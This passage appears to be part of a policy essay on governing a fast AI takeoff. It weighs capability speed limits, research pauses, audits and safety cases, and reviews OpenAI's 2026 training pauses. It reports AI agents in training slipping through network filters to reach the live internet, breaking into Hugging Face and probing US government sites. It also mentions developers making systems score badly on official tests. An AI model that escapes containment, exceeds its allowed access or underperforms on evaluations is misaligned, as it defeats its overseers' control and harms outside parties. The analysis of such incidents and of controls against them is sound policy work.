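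Reporting gives a government information but no means of acting on it. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest limits on how much AI capability may rise in a given period, and arrangements with data centres to pause particular research. Ord mentions similar speed limits, along with compulsory pauses whenever AI reaches certain levels of capability.

For example, a law might limit growth in capability to 21% a month. That would allow tenfold growth a year but rule out growth ten times as fast, which would multiply capability nearly sevenfold every month. With the limit, a four-month lead would continue to make the leader about 2.15 times as capable as its rival, instead of 2,150 times at the faster pace. The limit would therefore prevent much of the danger of local dominance without a merger.

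Such a law would need an agreed measure of capability, and developers might learn to make their systems score badly on the official test. Like a national ban, it would not stop developers in other countries.

A government could abuse these powers too. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let it slow every company except one it favours. This would be harder if the law set the same limit for every company and defined in advance what would trigger a pause.

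| Measure | If growth stays ordinary | If a fast local takeoff begins | Can a government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | Some paperwork and a risk of leaks | Gives earlier warning | Easily |
| Power to pause research | Little cost if unused, but open to abuse | Buys time, if officials act soon enough | Yes, by repealing the law |
| Limit on pace | No effect if set above the normal pace | Keeps leads from growing | Yes, but developers may then race |
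| Releasing model weights openly | Wider access and lower prices | Gives followers more to work with | No |
| A single project now | Loses the benefits of competition | Ends the race at home | With great difficulty |

Suppose that with reporting, audits and the power to order a pause, the loss is 0.2 in the ordinary world and 1 in a fast local takeoff, where officials may act too late. With C at 1 and D at 3 as before, this package has the lowest expected loss whenever q is between 9% and 44%. If q is lower, doing nothing is better, and if it is higher, a single project is. The numbers are invented, but they show why a moderate policy can be best for people with very different forecasts: it avoids the worst losses in both worlds, even if it isn't the best policy in either.

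Governments can also prepare without restricting anyone. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and research into how countries could verify an agreement to slow down. This work would be wasted if growth stayed ordinary, but the waste would do very little harm compared with a mistaken merger.

### What OpenAI's pause shows

OpenAI has already shown that a leading developer can halt its own work. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), on 20 September an AI agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network's filters, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the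 system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI had written down beforehand why it believed the training was safe. Its argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the incident exposed a gap in those controls, the company had a clear reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult.

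OpenAI has since made stopping faster. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People would probably take much longer to decide to give that order.

The pause is much weaker evidence that rival developers could halt together. OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. In a coordinated halt, each company would also need to know that the others had stopped, and would be tempted to continue in secret if it thought they had not.

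The companies would also have to agree on what counts as stopping. OpenAI had announced an earlier pause in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests went on while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. A rival that did the same during a coordinated halt might say it was keeping its promise.

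Stopping in September also meant losing fairly little ground to rivals. If capability grows tenfold a year, a company that stops for 11 days while its rivals continue loses about 7% relative to them. If growth were ten times as fast, its rivals would double their capability in those 11 days. A company that accepts a 7% loss might not stop if it meant falling that far behind, so its behaviour before an intelligence explosion is a poor guide to what it would do during one.

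Security gaps are also easier to agree on than excessive capability. OpenAI could find the gap, close it and resume. If developers stopped because AI had become too capable to control, they might not know what to fix or how long it would take.

OpenAI itself doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time AI reached an agreed threshold. The company said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass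 it.

Governments were not close to ordering a joint halt either. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The same week, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there.
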